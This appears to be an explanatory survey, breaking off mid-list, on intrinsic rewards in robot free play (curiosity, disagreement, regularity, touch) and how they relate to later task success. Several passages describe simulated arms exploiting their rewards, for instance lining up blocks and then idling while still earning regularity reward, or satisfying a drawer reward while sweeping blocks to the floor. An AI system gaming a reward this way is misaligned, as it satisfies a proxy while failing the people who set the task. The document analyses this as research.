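# Intrinsic rewards and task success in robot free play: where they diverge, why, and how to measure the gap

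## What is an exploring robot rewarded for, and what is it meant to become able to do?

Intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a robot, or a simulated one) spends some time learning without a task. During this time it receives an intrinsic reward, a number it computes from its own experience or from some general judgement of what is interesting. The reward might measure how surprising the last event was or how uncertain the next one is. Researchers call this phase free play, and they hope it will help the agent do better on the tasks that people give it afterwards. Much of the difficulty arises because the actions that earn intrinsic reward often differ from those that complete a task.

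A robot arm in free play might face a desk with a drawer, some blocks and a few buttons, with no assigned task. *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) introduces the problem with a similar scene. The arm could explore by moving through all the space it can reach, or by hitting the desk at various speeds. A person would go for the objects and the drawer, because any task that someone is likely to set will involve those. The desk exists as a simulated benchmark, RoboDesk, which *Guided Imitation of Task and Motion Planning* (2021) describes as a seven-jointed Panda arm with nine tasks, including opening the drawer, pressing a button, lifting a block and stacking blocks. During free play the arm gets no credit for any of these tasks, so something else has to determine which movements are better.

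### States, policies and returns

At each time step the world is in some state $s$: the angles of the joints, the positions of the blocks, how far the drawer is open. Often the robot has only a camera image of all this. It takes an action $a$, such as a small command to the motors, and the world passes to a new state $s'$. A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward $r$ arrives after every step, and learning consists of changing the policy so as to raise the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come with the distant ones counting for less:

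$$G_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{l}\, r_{t+l}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards matter compared with immediate ones. At 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away is worth about 37 percent of the same reward now, while at 0.9 it is worth practically nothing. An arm with a high $\gamma$ can therefore learn to make a series of unrewarded movements that lead to a later reward.

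A task reward is an external signal that the robot has achieved something people asked for. For the drawer, the obvious choice is 1 when the drawer is open past some threshold and 0 otherwise. This reward is sparse, meaning the robot receives it only when it completes the task. A designer can write a denser reward, with partial credit for bringing the gripper close to the handle, but must know each task in advance and write a separate reward for it.

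Sparse rewards are hard to find by accident, and until the first success the learning algorithm has nothing to reinforce. If opening the drawer took ten suitable commands in a row, and one random command in five were suitable at each step, a given run of ten would succeed about once in ten million tries. Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, describes an arm with no motor skills that is rewarded only for grasping and lifting an object, and considers it almost impossible that random movement would ever earn the reward. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, also expect random exploration to be futile in all but the simplest environments.

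### Where the reward comes from instead

The idea of filling this gap with a self-generated reward predates deep learning. Baldassarre credits Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first computational version, published in 1991 and based on a predictor's errors. Baldassarre also credits Andrew Barto and colleagues with linking the idea to reinforcement learning in 2004. In 2007 Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan separated knowledge-based motivations, which concern information about the world, from competence-based ones, which concern the ability to act in it.

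An early worked example shows the mechanism well. Singh, Barto and Chentanez, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, built a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks that turn music on and off, and a toy monkey. They designated changes in light and sound as salient events. Whenever one occurred, the agent received

$$r_{t+1} = \tau\,\bigl(1 - P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t)\bigr)$$

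where $P$ is the probability that the agent's own model gave to the event and $\tau$ is a constant. A light that comes on unexpectedly earns nearly $\tau$, and a fully expected one earns nothing. So the agent flicked the switch over and over, its model of the switch improved, the reward drained away, and it went on to harder events with the switch routine stored in a library of skills. The monkey cries out only if the room is dark, the music is on and the bell rings, which takes 14 actions. When that cry was the only task reward, an agent that also had the intrinsic reward learned to produce it much faster than one that did not, on the average of 100 repetitions. One reservation is that the designers picked light and sound as the salient events, and the monkey task consists of little else. The intrinsic reward named no task, but it already pointed at the right objects.

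Most later rewards do without hand-picked events. The simplest keeps the prediction error and applies it to everything. Pathak and colleagues, in their 2017 method, train a model to predict the features $\phi$ of the next state from the current state and action, and use its error as the reward:

$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\bigl\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \bigr\rVert^2$$

Here $\eta$ is a scaling factor. The features come from a second network that learns to predict which action led from one state to the next. Things the agent cannot affect, such as leaves moving in a breeze, don't help with that prediction, so the features tend to leave them out. On the desk, the reward is high when the arm knocks a block and the model fails to predict how the block tumbles. The reward for sweeping the arm through the air fades as the model learns to predict the motion.

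Random network distillation, which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced, changes the thing to predict. One neural network, $f$, has random weights that never change. A second, $\hat f$, trains on the agent's observations $x$ to imitate it, and the reward is the remaining discrepancy:

$$r = \bigl\lVert \hat f(x;\theta) - f(x) \bigr\rVert^2$$

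A network imitates $f$ well on inputs like those it has trained on and badly on others, so its error can be used to detect novelty even though the output of $f$ has no meaning in itself. The error can replace an older bonus such as $1/\sqrt{n(s)}$, where $n(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$, when camera images almost never repeat. The arm earns reward for any unfamiliar view, such as an open drawer, a block on the floor, or its own elbow at a new angle.

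Prediction error mixes two sorts of ignorance. Epistemic uncertainty is what more data would remove, and aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that no amount of data removes. Ensemble disagreement is an attempt to reward only the epistemic part. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, whose experiments include a real Sawyer arm, train several models on different samples of the same experience and reward the variance among their predictions. With $K$ models and predictions $\mu_k$, the version in Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, is

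$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(\mu_k(s,a) - \bar\mu(s,a)\bigr)^2$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average prediction. Where data is scarce the models differ. Where it is plentiful they agree, and this holds even for a random event, because with enough samples they all converge on its mean. Sekar and colleagues derive the formula as an approximation to expected information gain, the total uncertainty about the next observation minus the part that is mere noise. It has a practical advantage as well: nothing in it depends on what actually happens next, so the agent can estimate the reward of an action before taking it. The arm can seek out a push whose result its models disagree about, though it may equally seek out a posture it has not tried.

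State entropy makes no reference to prediction. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads, and the aim is to visit as wide a spread of states as possible. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) sets out the loop: estimate the distribution $d(s)$ of states that the policies so far have visited, take the gradient of the objective with respect to $d$ as the reward, train a new policy on it and add that policy to the mixture. For entropy, the gradient is $-\log d(s)$ up to a constant, which is large exactly where visits are rare. Nobody can estimate $d$ well for camera images, so Liu and Abbeel (2021), in *Behavior From the Void*, substitute the distance from each encoded state $z$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours in memory:

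$$r = \log\Bigl(c + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\bigl\lVert z - z^{(j)} \bigr\rVert^{n_z}\Bigr)$$

The constant $c$ keeps the logarithm stable and $n_z$ is the dimension of the encoding. This reward drives the arm towards configurations far from those already reached. The encoder alone determines how the distance between an open and a closed drawer compares with the distance between a raised and a lowered elbow.

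Empowerment concerns control. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the channel capacity from an agent's actuators to its sensors at a later time, that is, how much information the agent could send to its own future observations by choosing its actions:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a \mid s)} I(A; S' \mid s), \qquad I(A; S' \mid s) = H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s)$$

The mutual information $I$ is high when many different next states are possible and the choice of action determines which one occurs. In an example from Belikov's *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it reaches two bits on a grid where four moves lead to four different cells. It is zero when every action leads to the same next state, as *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) points out. To turn this into a reward for each step, Belikov trains a model $q$ to guess the action from the states before and after it, and sets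 the reward to $\log q(a \mid s, s') - \log \pi(a \mid s)$. An arm jammed against the desk gets little reward because all its commands have the same result. It gets more where different commands have visibly different results, whether or not an object is in reach.

Skill discovery applies the same principle to whole stretches of behaviour. In *Diversity is All You Need* (2018), the policy receives a randomly drawn label $z$, and a discriminator network is trained to predict that label from the states that follow. The reward for distinguishable skills is $\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$, where $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability the discriminator assigns to the correct label. With 50 equally likely labels, the reward is zero when the discriminator does no better than chance and reaches its maximum of $\log 50$, about 3.9, when the discriminator is certain of the correct label. One label might come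 to mean "gripper at the far left" and another "button down", and both earn the same reward if the discriminator identifies them equally well.

Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, sort 24 objectives of these kinds into curiosity, entropy and competency. A more recent source of reward fits none of the three. Sancaktar and colleagues show GPT-4 pairs of images from the environment, ask which is more interesting, and train a reward model on the answers. The arm then gets a high reward when, for example, the drawer opens, in addition to an ensemble-disagreement term. This still counts as intrinsic because the question to GPT-4 is about interest in general and names no task, but the reward is much closer to a human opinion of what is interesting about a desk than any of the formulas above.

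### Play first, tasks afterwards

Many systems add an intrinsic reward to the task reward and train on the sum. Free play separates exploration and the task into two phases. Baldassarre describes a competition with this design, called REAL (Robot open-Ended Autonomous Learning). In the first phase, a simulated robot with a camera, an arm and a gripper interacts freely with some objects, without goals or reward. In the second, the organisers ask it to recreate particular arrangements of those objects.

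Sekar and colleagues give the scheme as two short algorithms. In the play phase the agent repeats a cycle:

1. It trains a world model, meaning a learned model of what its actions lead to, on all the data so far.
2. It trains the ensemble on the same data.
3. It trains an exploration policy on ensemble disagreement, inside trajectories that the world model imagines.
4. It runs that policy in the environment and stores what happens.

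The agent then receives a task in the form of a reward function. It applies the function to its stored experience, learns to predict task reward from the model's internal states, trains a new policy in imagination, and then tries the task. Success at this point is called zero-shot performance because the agent has had no practice aimed at the task, although it has done a lot of computation to prepare for it. If the agent may also collect a small, fixed amount of experience on the task, the result is called few-shot adaptation.

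Learning a sparse task this way requires play data that includes at least one success. If the drawer never opened during play, the reward function returns zero for every stored moment, and the predictor has no example of success to learn from. Liu and Abbeel explicitly assume that a good exploration strategy must visit, with high probability, any state that some later task might reward.

Methods differ in what the agent carries from one phase to the next. Sekar and colleagues keep the recorded data and the world model. Keller and colleagues do the same in their adaptation tests, but start the task policy from scratch so that no benefit can come from a ready-made policy. Liu and Abbeel carry over the exploration policy itself, together with its estimates of future reward, and fine-tune both. *Diversity is All You Need* and Singh and colleagues carry over a library of skills. What play needs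 to produce depends on what is carried over. A single clumsy opening of the drawer is useful data for a world model, but a policy that did it once by luck may be unable to do it again.

### Four quantities

It is easy to speak of exploration "going well" without saying which of several numbers went up. At least four things could be meant.

The intrinsic return is the total of intrinsic reward over a period of play, and it is what the algorithm optimises.

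The completion count is the number of times a task's success condition comes true during play, whether or not the agent was pursuing that task. Video-game experiments use the score similarly. Pathak and colleagues, testing disagreement on Atari games, hide the score from the agent and use it only "as a proxy to evaluate the quality of exploration". A proxy is a quantity that one optimises or measures in place of the one that matters. Burda and colleagues did the same in Montezuma's Revenge, where four of five runs of their best setting reached 6,700 points at some moment, although the agent was never rewarded for points. The scores did not stay high, because such an agent has no incentive to repeat an interaction that has become routine.

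Later performance is the robot's success, zero-shot or few-shot, on tasks that people set after free play. For Baldassarre, an intrinsic motivation shows its usefulness only at this stage, and the delay makes its effectiveness hard to measure. Researchers are therefore understandably tempted to report measures that are available sooner.

A task reward can also fail to capture what the designer wanted. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues, 2026) describes an engineer writing a reward for a dishwashing robot. The engineer might start with dishes washed per minute, but should count only unbroken dishes, perhaps give delicate glasses more weight, and also reward the robot for being quiet and saving energy. These weights are arbitrary, and they go wrong when the robot moves to a student canteen with no glassware. At the desk, opening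 a drawer past its threshold satisfies the task reward even if the arm swept every block onto the floor on the way. Most people who ask for an open drawer would not be satisfied with that.

So what would it mean for intrinsic return to predict the other three? Take a set of play runs $i$, all with the same robot, the same desk and the same number of steps. Let $R_i$ be the intrinsic return of a run and $Y_i$ one of the other quantities, for instance zero-shot success at opening the drawer. Then $R$ predicts $Y$ over that set of runs if, for two runs drawn at random that differ in both,

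$$\Pr\bigl(Y_i > Y_j \,\big|\, R_i > R_j\bigr) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Doubling this probability and subtracting one gives a rank correlation between −1 and 1. For the designer's wishes, $Y$ has to be a person's ranking of the runs, because no sensor measures them. Each of the three needs its own test, because a run with a high return could have many completions in play but lead to poor performance later.

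The definition doesn't specify which runs to compare, and the claim depends on that choice. If the runs share a reward function and differ only in their random seed, the claim is that those that happen to collect more reward become more capable. If the runs have different reward functions, their raw returns can't be compared, because one reward is a variance of predicted features and another is a difference of log-probabilities. Burda and colleagues and Liu and Abbeel also rescale their rewards continually during training, so the units change even within a run. Comparing runs across reward functions requires scoring all of them with the same fixed scorer.

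Comparing early and late moments of a single run is even more misleading. Ensemble disagreement shrinks as the models learn, so near the end of play they may predict the drawer's behavior far better than at the start, while the arm receives far less reward per step. A negative correlation between reward and success over time would then be a sign of learning. Cumulative totals have the opposite problem. Intrinsic return and completion count both grow as play goes on, so they would correlate even if they were unrelated. This is why the runs in the definition have equal length.

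Even a strong correlation between $R$ and $Y$ across existing runs would not show that raising intrinsic reward makes robots more capable. The agent is trained to increase $R$, and may reach high values by means that none of those runs used. To test for a causal effect, an experimenter has to raise $R$ deliberately, for instance with a better optimiser, hold the amount of play fixed, and see whether $Y$ also rises.

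## What do robot arms do when only an intrinsic reward drives them?

In simulation, an arm in free play often spends most of its time moving through empty air. To change this, three studies published between 2022 and 2026 built a preference into the play, the first for separate objects, the second for orderly arrangements, and the third for the feel of contact. In all three, the arm interacted more with objects, but the choice of preference also affected which tasks it could do afterwards.

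### Why contact is rare

Almost everything people ask a robot arm to do involves touching something, but the arm touches something in only a tiny fraction of the positions it can reach. If four 5-centimetre blocks lie on a table and the gripper can move through a region 80 centimetres wide, 80 deep and 40 high, the space within one centimetre of a block is about a third of one percent of that region. Even there, the gripper may only brush a block. To lift one, it has to come down with a finger on each side, close, and rise.

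The boundary between touching and not touching is also sharp. *Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction* (Iten, Proshkin and colleagues, 2026) compares a gripper one centimetre above an object with a gripper pressing into it. The two states are close by any ordinary measure of distance, but their dynamics are quite different, and the robot can learn about grasping only from the second. A reward for reaching distant states therefore provides little incentive to cross that last centimetre. *ContactExplorer* (2026), which studies many-fingered hands, raises the same objection to rewarding novelty in the distance between hand and object.

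A reward for uncertainty may do no better, because the arm can also earn it by trying new postures and speeds in empty air, even though an untrained model is most uncertain about collisions.

The models in an ensemble can also agree on a wrong prediction about an object. Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius (2022), in *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation*, mapped where their models disagreed across a simulated floor with objects on it. Ordinary neural networks that had seen few collisions all predicted that the agent would pass straight through an object, and because they agreed, the object earned no reward. Sancaktar, Piater and Martius (2023) write in *Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play* that once one model learns that objects move, disagreement rises, and the agent repeats the contact until the other models have learned it too. The first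 few contacts are therefore partly luck, and later exploration depends heavily on how early they happen.

### Models that treat objects separately

The 2022 study introduced CEE-US, short for "curious exploration using epistemic uncertainty via structured models". Its reward is the disagreement among an ensemble of five models, and it has no term for objects or contact. The preference for objects comes from the models, which are graph neural networks. Each has a node for every object and a connection between every pair of objects. Within each model, one small network computes how any object moves, and another computes how any two affect each other. Because all the objects share these networks, what a model learns from pushing one block applies immediately to the others.

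CEE-US also chooses its actions by planning, whereas most earlier methods trained an exploration policy. At each step the planner samples 128 sequences of 30 actions, predicts the outcome of each one with all five models, and adds up the models' disagreement over the sequence. It keeps the ten sequences with the highest totals, samples new ones near them, and does this for three rounds. The robot then carries out a single action and the planning starts again. Thirty steps is a little over a second of movement, enough to reach a nearby block and knock it over.

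Sancaktar and colleagues tested the method in two simulated environments, with three random seeds each. In Playground, a ball-shaped agent slides across a floor and pushes four objects. In Construction, a robot arm with seven joints plays with four blocks on a surface so large that nothing can fall off it. Play in Construction lasted 300 rounds of 2,000 steps, or between six and seven hours of robot time.

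The measure they used is the interaction rate, the share of play time in which objects are touched or moved. For a run of $T$ steps it is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{some object moves at step } t\bigr]$$

with separate counts for moving one object, moving two or more, flipping an object, and having an object in the air. Under CEE-US the arm was repeatedly moving single blocks after eight rounds, which is about 11 minutes of robot time. It was picking blocks up after about 30 rounds, or 40 minutes. After 50 rounds, a little over an hour, it was often throwing blocks, flipping them and moving several at once.

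The three comparison methods each trained an exploration policy with an existing intrinsic reward: one-step ensemble disagreement, random network distillation, or the prediction error of a single model. In Construction, the arm rarely touched a block under any of these rewards, even after all 300 rounds. In Playground, the agent mostly stayed in open space or at the walls, though with random network distillation it eventually touched objects in at least a tenth of the time steps.

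CEE-US has nearly the same reward as the older disagreement method but differs in its models and its planner, so the reward alone may not explain this difference. When ordinary networks replaced the graph networks and the planner stayed the same, the arm reached similar kinds of play but much later, needing about ten times as much experience in Playground. When the planner pursued the random network distillation reward with ordinary networks as the world model, the arm handled objects far more than a policy trained on that reward did. So part of the waving in empty air was a failure to optimise the reward. An exploration policy learns from past rewards, which go out of date as the models improve, whereas a planner recalculates the rewards at every step.

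Under the comparison methods, the arm spent hours in free space, but the data it collected was poor even for learning to move there, at least with the training method that Sancaktar and colleagues used. They labelled each method's recordings of play with task rewards and trained new policies on them without further interaction. For moving the gripper to a given point, which requires no contact, the policies succeeded in 19 percent of attempts with data from random network distillation, 20 percent with data from prediction error and 94 percent with CEE-US data. For picking up one block and moving it to a target, the figures were 7, 7 and 43 percent, in the same order.

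CEE-US can also attempt a task without training a policy if its planner uses the task's reward function instead of disagreement. In Construction tasks with four blocks, it brought 97 percent of blocks to their targets in pick-and-place, flipped 88 percent, and threw 61 percent onto distant goal areas. With ordinary networks, the planner achieved 83, 25 and 32 percent. In a preliminary test on RoboDesk, the simulated desk with the drawer, CEE-US opened the drawer in 97 percent of attempts.

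The planner did much worse at stacking. It stacked two blocks in 91 percent of attempts, three in 27 percent and four in 2 percent. Some of that drop comes from the task, since a tower counts only if every block is in place. The next study examined whether the way the arm had played was another cause.

### Why disagreement does not build towers

Some events are much harder than others for a model with limited capacity to predict. If the arm throws a block or knocks it spinning, a small error in predicting its initial motion soon becomes a large error in predicting where it ends up. The models' predictions continue to differ, so the arm continues to throw and flip blocks. A block resting squarely on another is easy to predict, so it brings almost no reward. Sancaktar, Piater and Martius call this a preference for chaos and argue that it leaves alignment, balance and stability underexplored.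 They also cite observations from developmental psychology that children move from random actions on objects to deliberate, stable constructions at around the age of two.

Their remedy, RaIR (short for "regularity as intrinsic reward"), pays the arm for arrangements that repeat themselves. In the version they used for play, the calculation goes as follows. Take every pair of blocks and measure how far apart the two are along the table in each direction, $x$ and $y$, ignoring signs. Round these distances to the width of a block. Then count how often each rounded pair of distances occurs. If a share $p(x)$ of the pairs has relation $x$, the reward is the negative entropy of the shares:

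$$r_{\text{RaIR}}(s) = \sum_{x} p(x)\,\log p(x)$$

The reward is at most zero, which it reaches when all the pairs have the same relation. Three blocks, for example, form three pairs. If the blocks lie scattered, the three relations are all different and the reward is $-\log 3$, about −1.10. If they form an evenly spaced row, the two neighbouring pairs have the same relation and the pair at the ends has another, so the shares are two thirds and one third and the reward is about −0.64. If they form a tower, every pair is zero apart in both directions, so all three relations are the same and the reward is 0.

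The tower scores highest because the calculation leaves out height. With height included, the three-block tower has two neighbouring pairs one block apart and one pair two blocks apart, and it scores −0.64, the same as the row. The planner then builds rows on the ground, which are easier to make. The designers left height out on purpose to favour vertical arrangements, so the choice of coordinates reflects what people like to do with blocks, even though the reward specifies no task.

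When this reward is used alone, the arm lines up some blocks in a spaced row, then avoids touching anything for the rest of the episode while still earning a high intrinsic reward. Almost any contact would spoil the row, and the planner doesn't plan far enough ahead to find something better. Early in training, the arm remains fairly active because its models are poor and wrongly predict that various movements will produce neat patterns. As the models improve, these errors disappear and the arm moves blocks less.

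Sancaktar and colleagues therefore added the disagreement reward of CEE-US, $r_{\text{dis}}$, back in:

$$r = r_{\text{RaIR}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{dis}}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the arm built towers and rows during play but also had an incentive to knock them down again. With $\lambda = 1$, its play again resembled that of CEE-US. The experiment used the Construction environment with six blocks, five seeds, and again 300 rounds of 2,000 steps. All the comparison methods used the same kind of planner and graph networks, so the comparison is much fairer than the one in 2022. The table gives the success rates on tasks that the planner attempted after play, without practice. The last row comes from a planner that used the simulator as a perfect model, so it indicates how hard each task is for the planner.

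| Reward during play | Tower of 3 | Two towers of 2 | Pyramid of 5 | Pyramid of 6 | Pick and place, 6 blocks | Throwing, 4 blocks | Flipping, 4 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularity and disagreement | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Regularity alone | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| Disagreement (CEE-US) | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
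| Random network distillation | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Disagreement, one step ahead | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| *Perfect model* | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Adding regularity nearly doubled the success rate for a tower of three and more than tripled it for a pyramid of five. The success rate for throwing fell from 49 to 32 percent. The rate for flipping also fell, but its results vary so much between seeds that the difference may be chance. Success at ordinary pick-and-place did not change. In a variant with a ball, a column and a flat block in place of some of the cubes, regularity again helped with stacking. The success rate for a cube and a ball, for example, rose from 38 to 66 percent.

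CEE-US stacks three blocks in 40 percent of attempts here, compared with 27 percent in the earlier study. The two studies used different numbers of blocks and different planners. The planner here had a shorter horizon and scored each plan by its best moment, while the earlier one scored it by the total over the whole plan. With a perfect model, a planner that used the best moment stacked three blocks in 99 percent of attempts, compared with 47 percent for one that used the total. A low score after play can therefore result from the planner as well as from what the robot learned, which makes success rates from different studies hard to compare.

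### What the interaction rate leaves out

The interaction rate is easy to record and requires no task, which makes it an attractive measure of play. A rate near zero is a bad sign, as the older methods in the 2022 study show. But among runs in which the arm handles objects, a higher rate is a much less reliable sign of later success.

In the 2022 study, Sancaktar and colleagues also ran their planner and graph networks with the random network distillation reward. The arm kept blocks in the air for more of the time than under CEE-US, especially between rounds 100 and 200, but it did no better at pick-and-place or stacking, the two tasks where lifting matters most. This is probably because once the graph networks can predict the lifting of one block, they can predict it for any block, and their disagreement falls. The novelty reward comes from a separate network that doesn't generalize across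 blocks in this way, so the arm kept earning it by carrying each block through every part of the air, and most of the extra lifting was repetition.

In the 2023 study, random network distillation and one-step disagreement led to less object handling than CEE-US, but all three methods succeeded at pick-and-place about 90 percent of the time. A modest amount of contact seems to be enough for an easy task. The first two methods almost never built a tower of three, so the reduced contact did matter for stacking.

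Air time can also build up while the robot learns little. Sancaktar and colleagues count a block as in the air if it rests on top of another block, so a finished tower adds to the air time at every step, even when the arm is idle. A gripper that held one block up and never moved would also add to it. Reporting the counts separately, as both studies do, helps because an arm that keeps pushing one block can have the same overall rate as an arm that tries many things with all the blocks.

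### Curiosity about touch

The interaction rate measures contact, but an arm can also be rewarded for contact directly. *Improved Learning of Robot Manipulation Tasks via Tactile Intrinsic Motivation* (Vulin, Christen and colleagues, 2021) does this with force sensors on the end of a simulated arm. The method adds up the sensor readings over the episode. Once the sum passes a threshold, 10 newtons for pushing and for pick-and-place, the arm receives a constant reward until the episode ends. The arm learned its tasks faster when this touch reward was combined with a task reward that had three times the weight. The touch reward was meant to bring the arm to the object, after which the task reward could take over. In free play there is no task reward, so an arm with only the touch reward could press on a block until it passed the threshold and then do nothing.

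The method that Iten and colleagues propose, TACEX, rewards uncertainty about what the arm will feel. The gripper has a tactile sensor that produces a force map, a small grid in which each cell records the pressure and the sideways force at one point. An ensemble predicts the next state in three parts: an encoding $v$ of the camera image, an encoding $\iota$ of the force map, and a further internal encoding $z$ of the robot's state. The intrinsic reward is proportional to

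$$\omega_v\,\lVert \sigma^{v}(s,a)\rVert + \omega_\iota\,\lVert \sigma^{\iota}(s,a)\rVert + \omega_z\,\lVert \sigma^{z}(s,a)\rVert$$

where each $\sigma$ is the disagreement about one part and the weights $\omega$ are fixed by hand.

Splitting the disagreement into separate terms can greatly increase the reward for touching an object. The usual method takes the length of a single vector that contains all the disagreements. Suppose the disagreement about vision has length 0.7 and the disagreement about touch has length 0.2. The combined length is $\sqrt{0.49 + 0.04}$, about 0.73, so touching the object raises the reward by less than 0.03. With a separate term of weight one, it raises the reward by the full 0.2. If the other two weights are zero, disagreement about touch is the only source of reward, and the arm can earn very little in empty air once the models have learned that nothing happens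 there.

Iten and colleagues simulated one gripper and one object with no task reward. They compared six weightings of the intrinsic reward, including touch alone, touch with vision, and the internal encoding alone, and ran each with five seeds. The gripper interacted with the object and tried to grasp it much more often when the reward included touch, and rarely engaged with it otherwise. These results support the worry about uncertainty in empty air more directly than the 2022 comparison does, because these runs differ in which signals the reward includes.

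They then labelled the recordings of play with a sparse reward for lifting the object to a target, and trained a policy on them with no further interaction. Policies trained on recordings made with touch in the reward earned higher returns. The touch-driven gripper also handled the object more than an agent trained on the sparse task reward from the start. This fits the earlier point that an agent learns nothing from a task reward it never finds.

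### One object or several

With several objects on the table, a high rate of grasping could mean that the gripper returns to the same object every time. Iten and colleagues repeated the experiment with four objects and measured how evenly the grasps were spread. If $p_i$ is the share of grasps that went to object $i$, the effective number of objects is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = 2^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

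If all of 100 grasps go to one object, the entropy $H$ is 0 and the effective number is 1. If two objects get 50 each, $H$ is 1 and the effective number is 2. If each of the four objects gets 25, the effective number is 4. Uneven shares give values in between. For example, 80 grasps of one object and 20 of another give an effective number of about 1.65.

Different grasping patterns can give about the same number. The gripper with the 50–50 split ignored two of the objects completely. A split of 80, 7, 7 and 6 also gives about 2, but that gripper tried all four objects and had a strong favourite. The measure also doesn't depend on how many grasps there were, so it is useful only alongside the frequency of grasping. Two grasps in a whole run, one each of two objects, would give exactly 2.

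When the reward used touch alone, the effective number was close to 1. The gripper found an object and stayed with it. Adding vision raised the number to about 2. A plausible reason is that a held object can keep producing new sensations as it slips, turns and presses at new angles, so the touch reward gives little incentive to let go. An object that the gripper has hardly moved still carries visual uncertainty, which can draw the gripper away from the one it holds.

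Narrower play led to slightly better performance on the next task, picking up and placing a single object, unsurprisingly, since the task suited it. The gripper that had practised on two objects might well have done better if the task had used an object chosen at random from the four, but the experiment did not test this.

A second set of experiments in the same study gives some support to the broader mixture, but it did not test free play, because training used a task reward as well as the intrinsic one. Iten and colleagues left a large pretrained robot policy unchanged and trained a small network to steer it towards household tasks, such as putting a bottle of ketchup on a tray. Over five such tasks, with ten seeds each, touch with vision had the highest average final return on every task. It also did better than two variants that replaced the force map with a single total, one of which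 rewarded the amount of touch, much as Vulin and colleagues had done.

### The tasks that each preference suits

All of these methods work without a specified task, but their designers each guessed what the tasks would be like.

CEE-US assumes that future tasks will consist of moving separate, solid objects. The simulator supplies the position, orientation and speed of every block, and the networks treat each block as a unit. This design would suit folding a towel or pouring water badly, because cloth and water don't come in a fixed number of units with one position each. The disagreement reward also favors violent motion, which prepares the robot well for throwing but poorly for tasks where an object has to stay where the robot puts it. The planner looks only about a second ahead, so play is unlikely to produce results that take many steps and earn little intrinsic reward until the last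 one.

RaIR is based on the assumption that people will want things lined up or stacked, which is often true of blocks, plates and boxes. The measured drop in performance was in throwing, and one would expect similar drops in scattering seed, shaking a jar, or packing odd shapes into a bag, where the best arrangement may have no repeated pattern. The version used in play also compares distances along two fixed directions, so a neat row at an angle to the table's edge can score lower than the same row parallel to it. When Sancaktar and colleagues applied the method to a simulated four-legged robot, with the joints in place of blocks, it improved the robot's later performance at holding poses only marginally.

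TACEX assumes that what is worth learning can be felt at the gripper. This assumption is very good for grasping, but worse for tasks where the robot should avoid contact, such as reaching past a row of glasses, or where the important event happens away from the sensor, such as pushing one block with another. With touch alone, TACEX also assumes that one object is enough. The reward does not limit how hard the gripper presses, and Iten and colleagues acknowledge that it does not enforce safe forces. They tested no fragile or soft objects, and all of their experiments were in simulation. On a real robot, sensor noise and wear could also generate intrinsic reward.

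Hands with several fingers make this last difficulty worse. *ContactExplorer* reports that their force readings are full of spikes and jumps, and that predictions of them are unreliable. It therefore rewards new combinations of finger and object region, regardless of the size of the force. *PlayPolicy* (2026) learns from recordings of people playing instead of using curiosity, arguing that curiosity does not steer such hands towards safe contact centred on objects. People playing with objects already avoid breaking them, and mostly do the kinds of things that people will later ask a robot to do.

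## What does a task completed during play show?

A person who steers a robot arm in play usually completes tasks on purpose. *Learning Latent Plans from Play* (2019) describes seven hours of such play, in which the operator used virtual-reality controls to move the arm at a simulated desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a block and three buttons. If the block ends up on the shelf, that stretch of play could serve as a demonstration of putting it there, since the operator presumably meant to. An arm that plays for an intrinsic reward also opens drawers and moves blocks, and researchers count the tasks it completes as evidence that its play is useful. But nobody wanted those particular results, so it is harder to tell what a completed task shows.

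SENSEI (Sancaktar et al., 2025) is a good case to examine because it reports both how often the arm moved objects and how often it completed tasks, for several intrinsic rewards. Sancaktar and colleagues also openly acknowledge that some completions happened by accident.

### From pairs of images to a reward

SENSEI gets its reward from a vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images. The technique comes from work on the dungeon game NetHack, in which Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, showed the language model Llama 2 pairs of messages from the game, asked which it preferred, and trained a reward on the answers. A robot's desk displays no messages, so Sancaktar and colleagues had GPT-4 compare camera images instead. At the simulated desk, RoboDesk, they went through four steps:

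1. They let an agent explore for a million steps with Plan2Explore, the ensemble-disagreement method of Sekar and colleagues, and kept the images.
2. They showed GPT-4 200,000 pairs of these images and asked which image in each pair was more interesting. GPT-4 could also choose both or say that it had no clue.
3. They trained a small network, $R$, to give each image a score that fits these choices.
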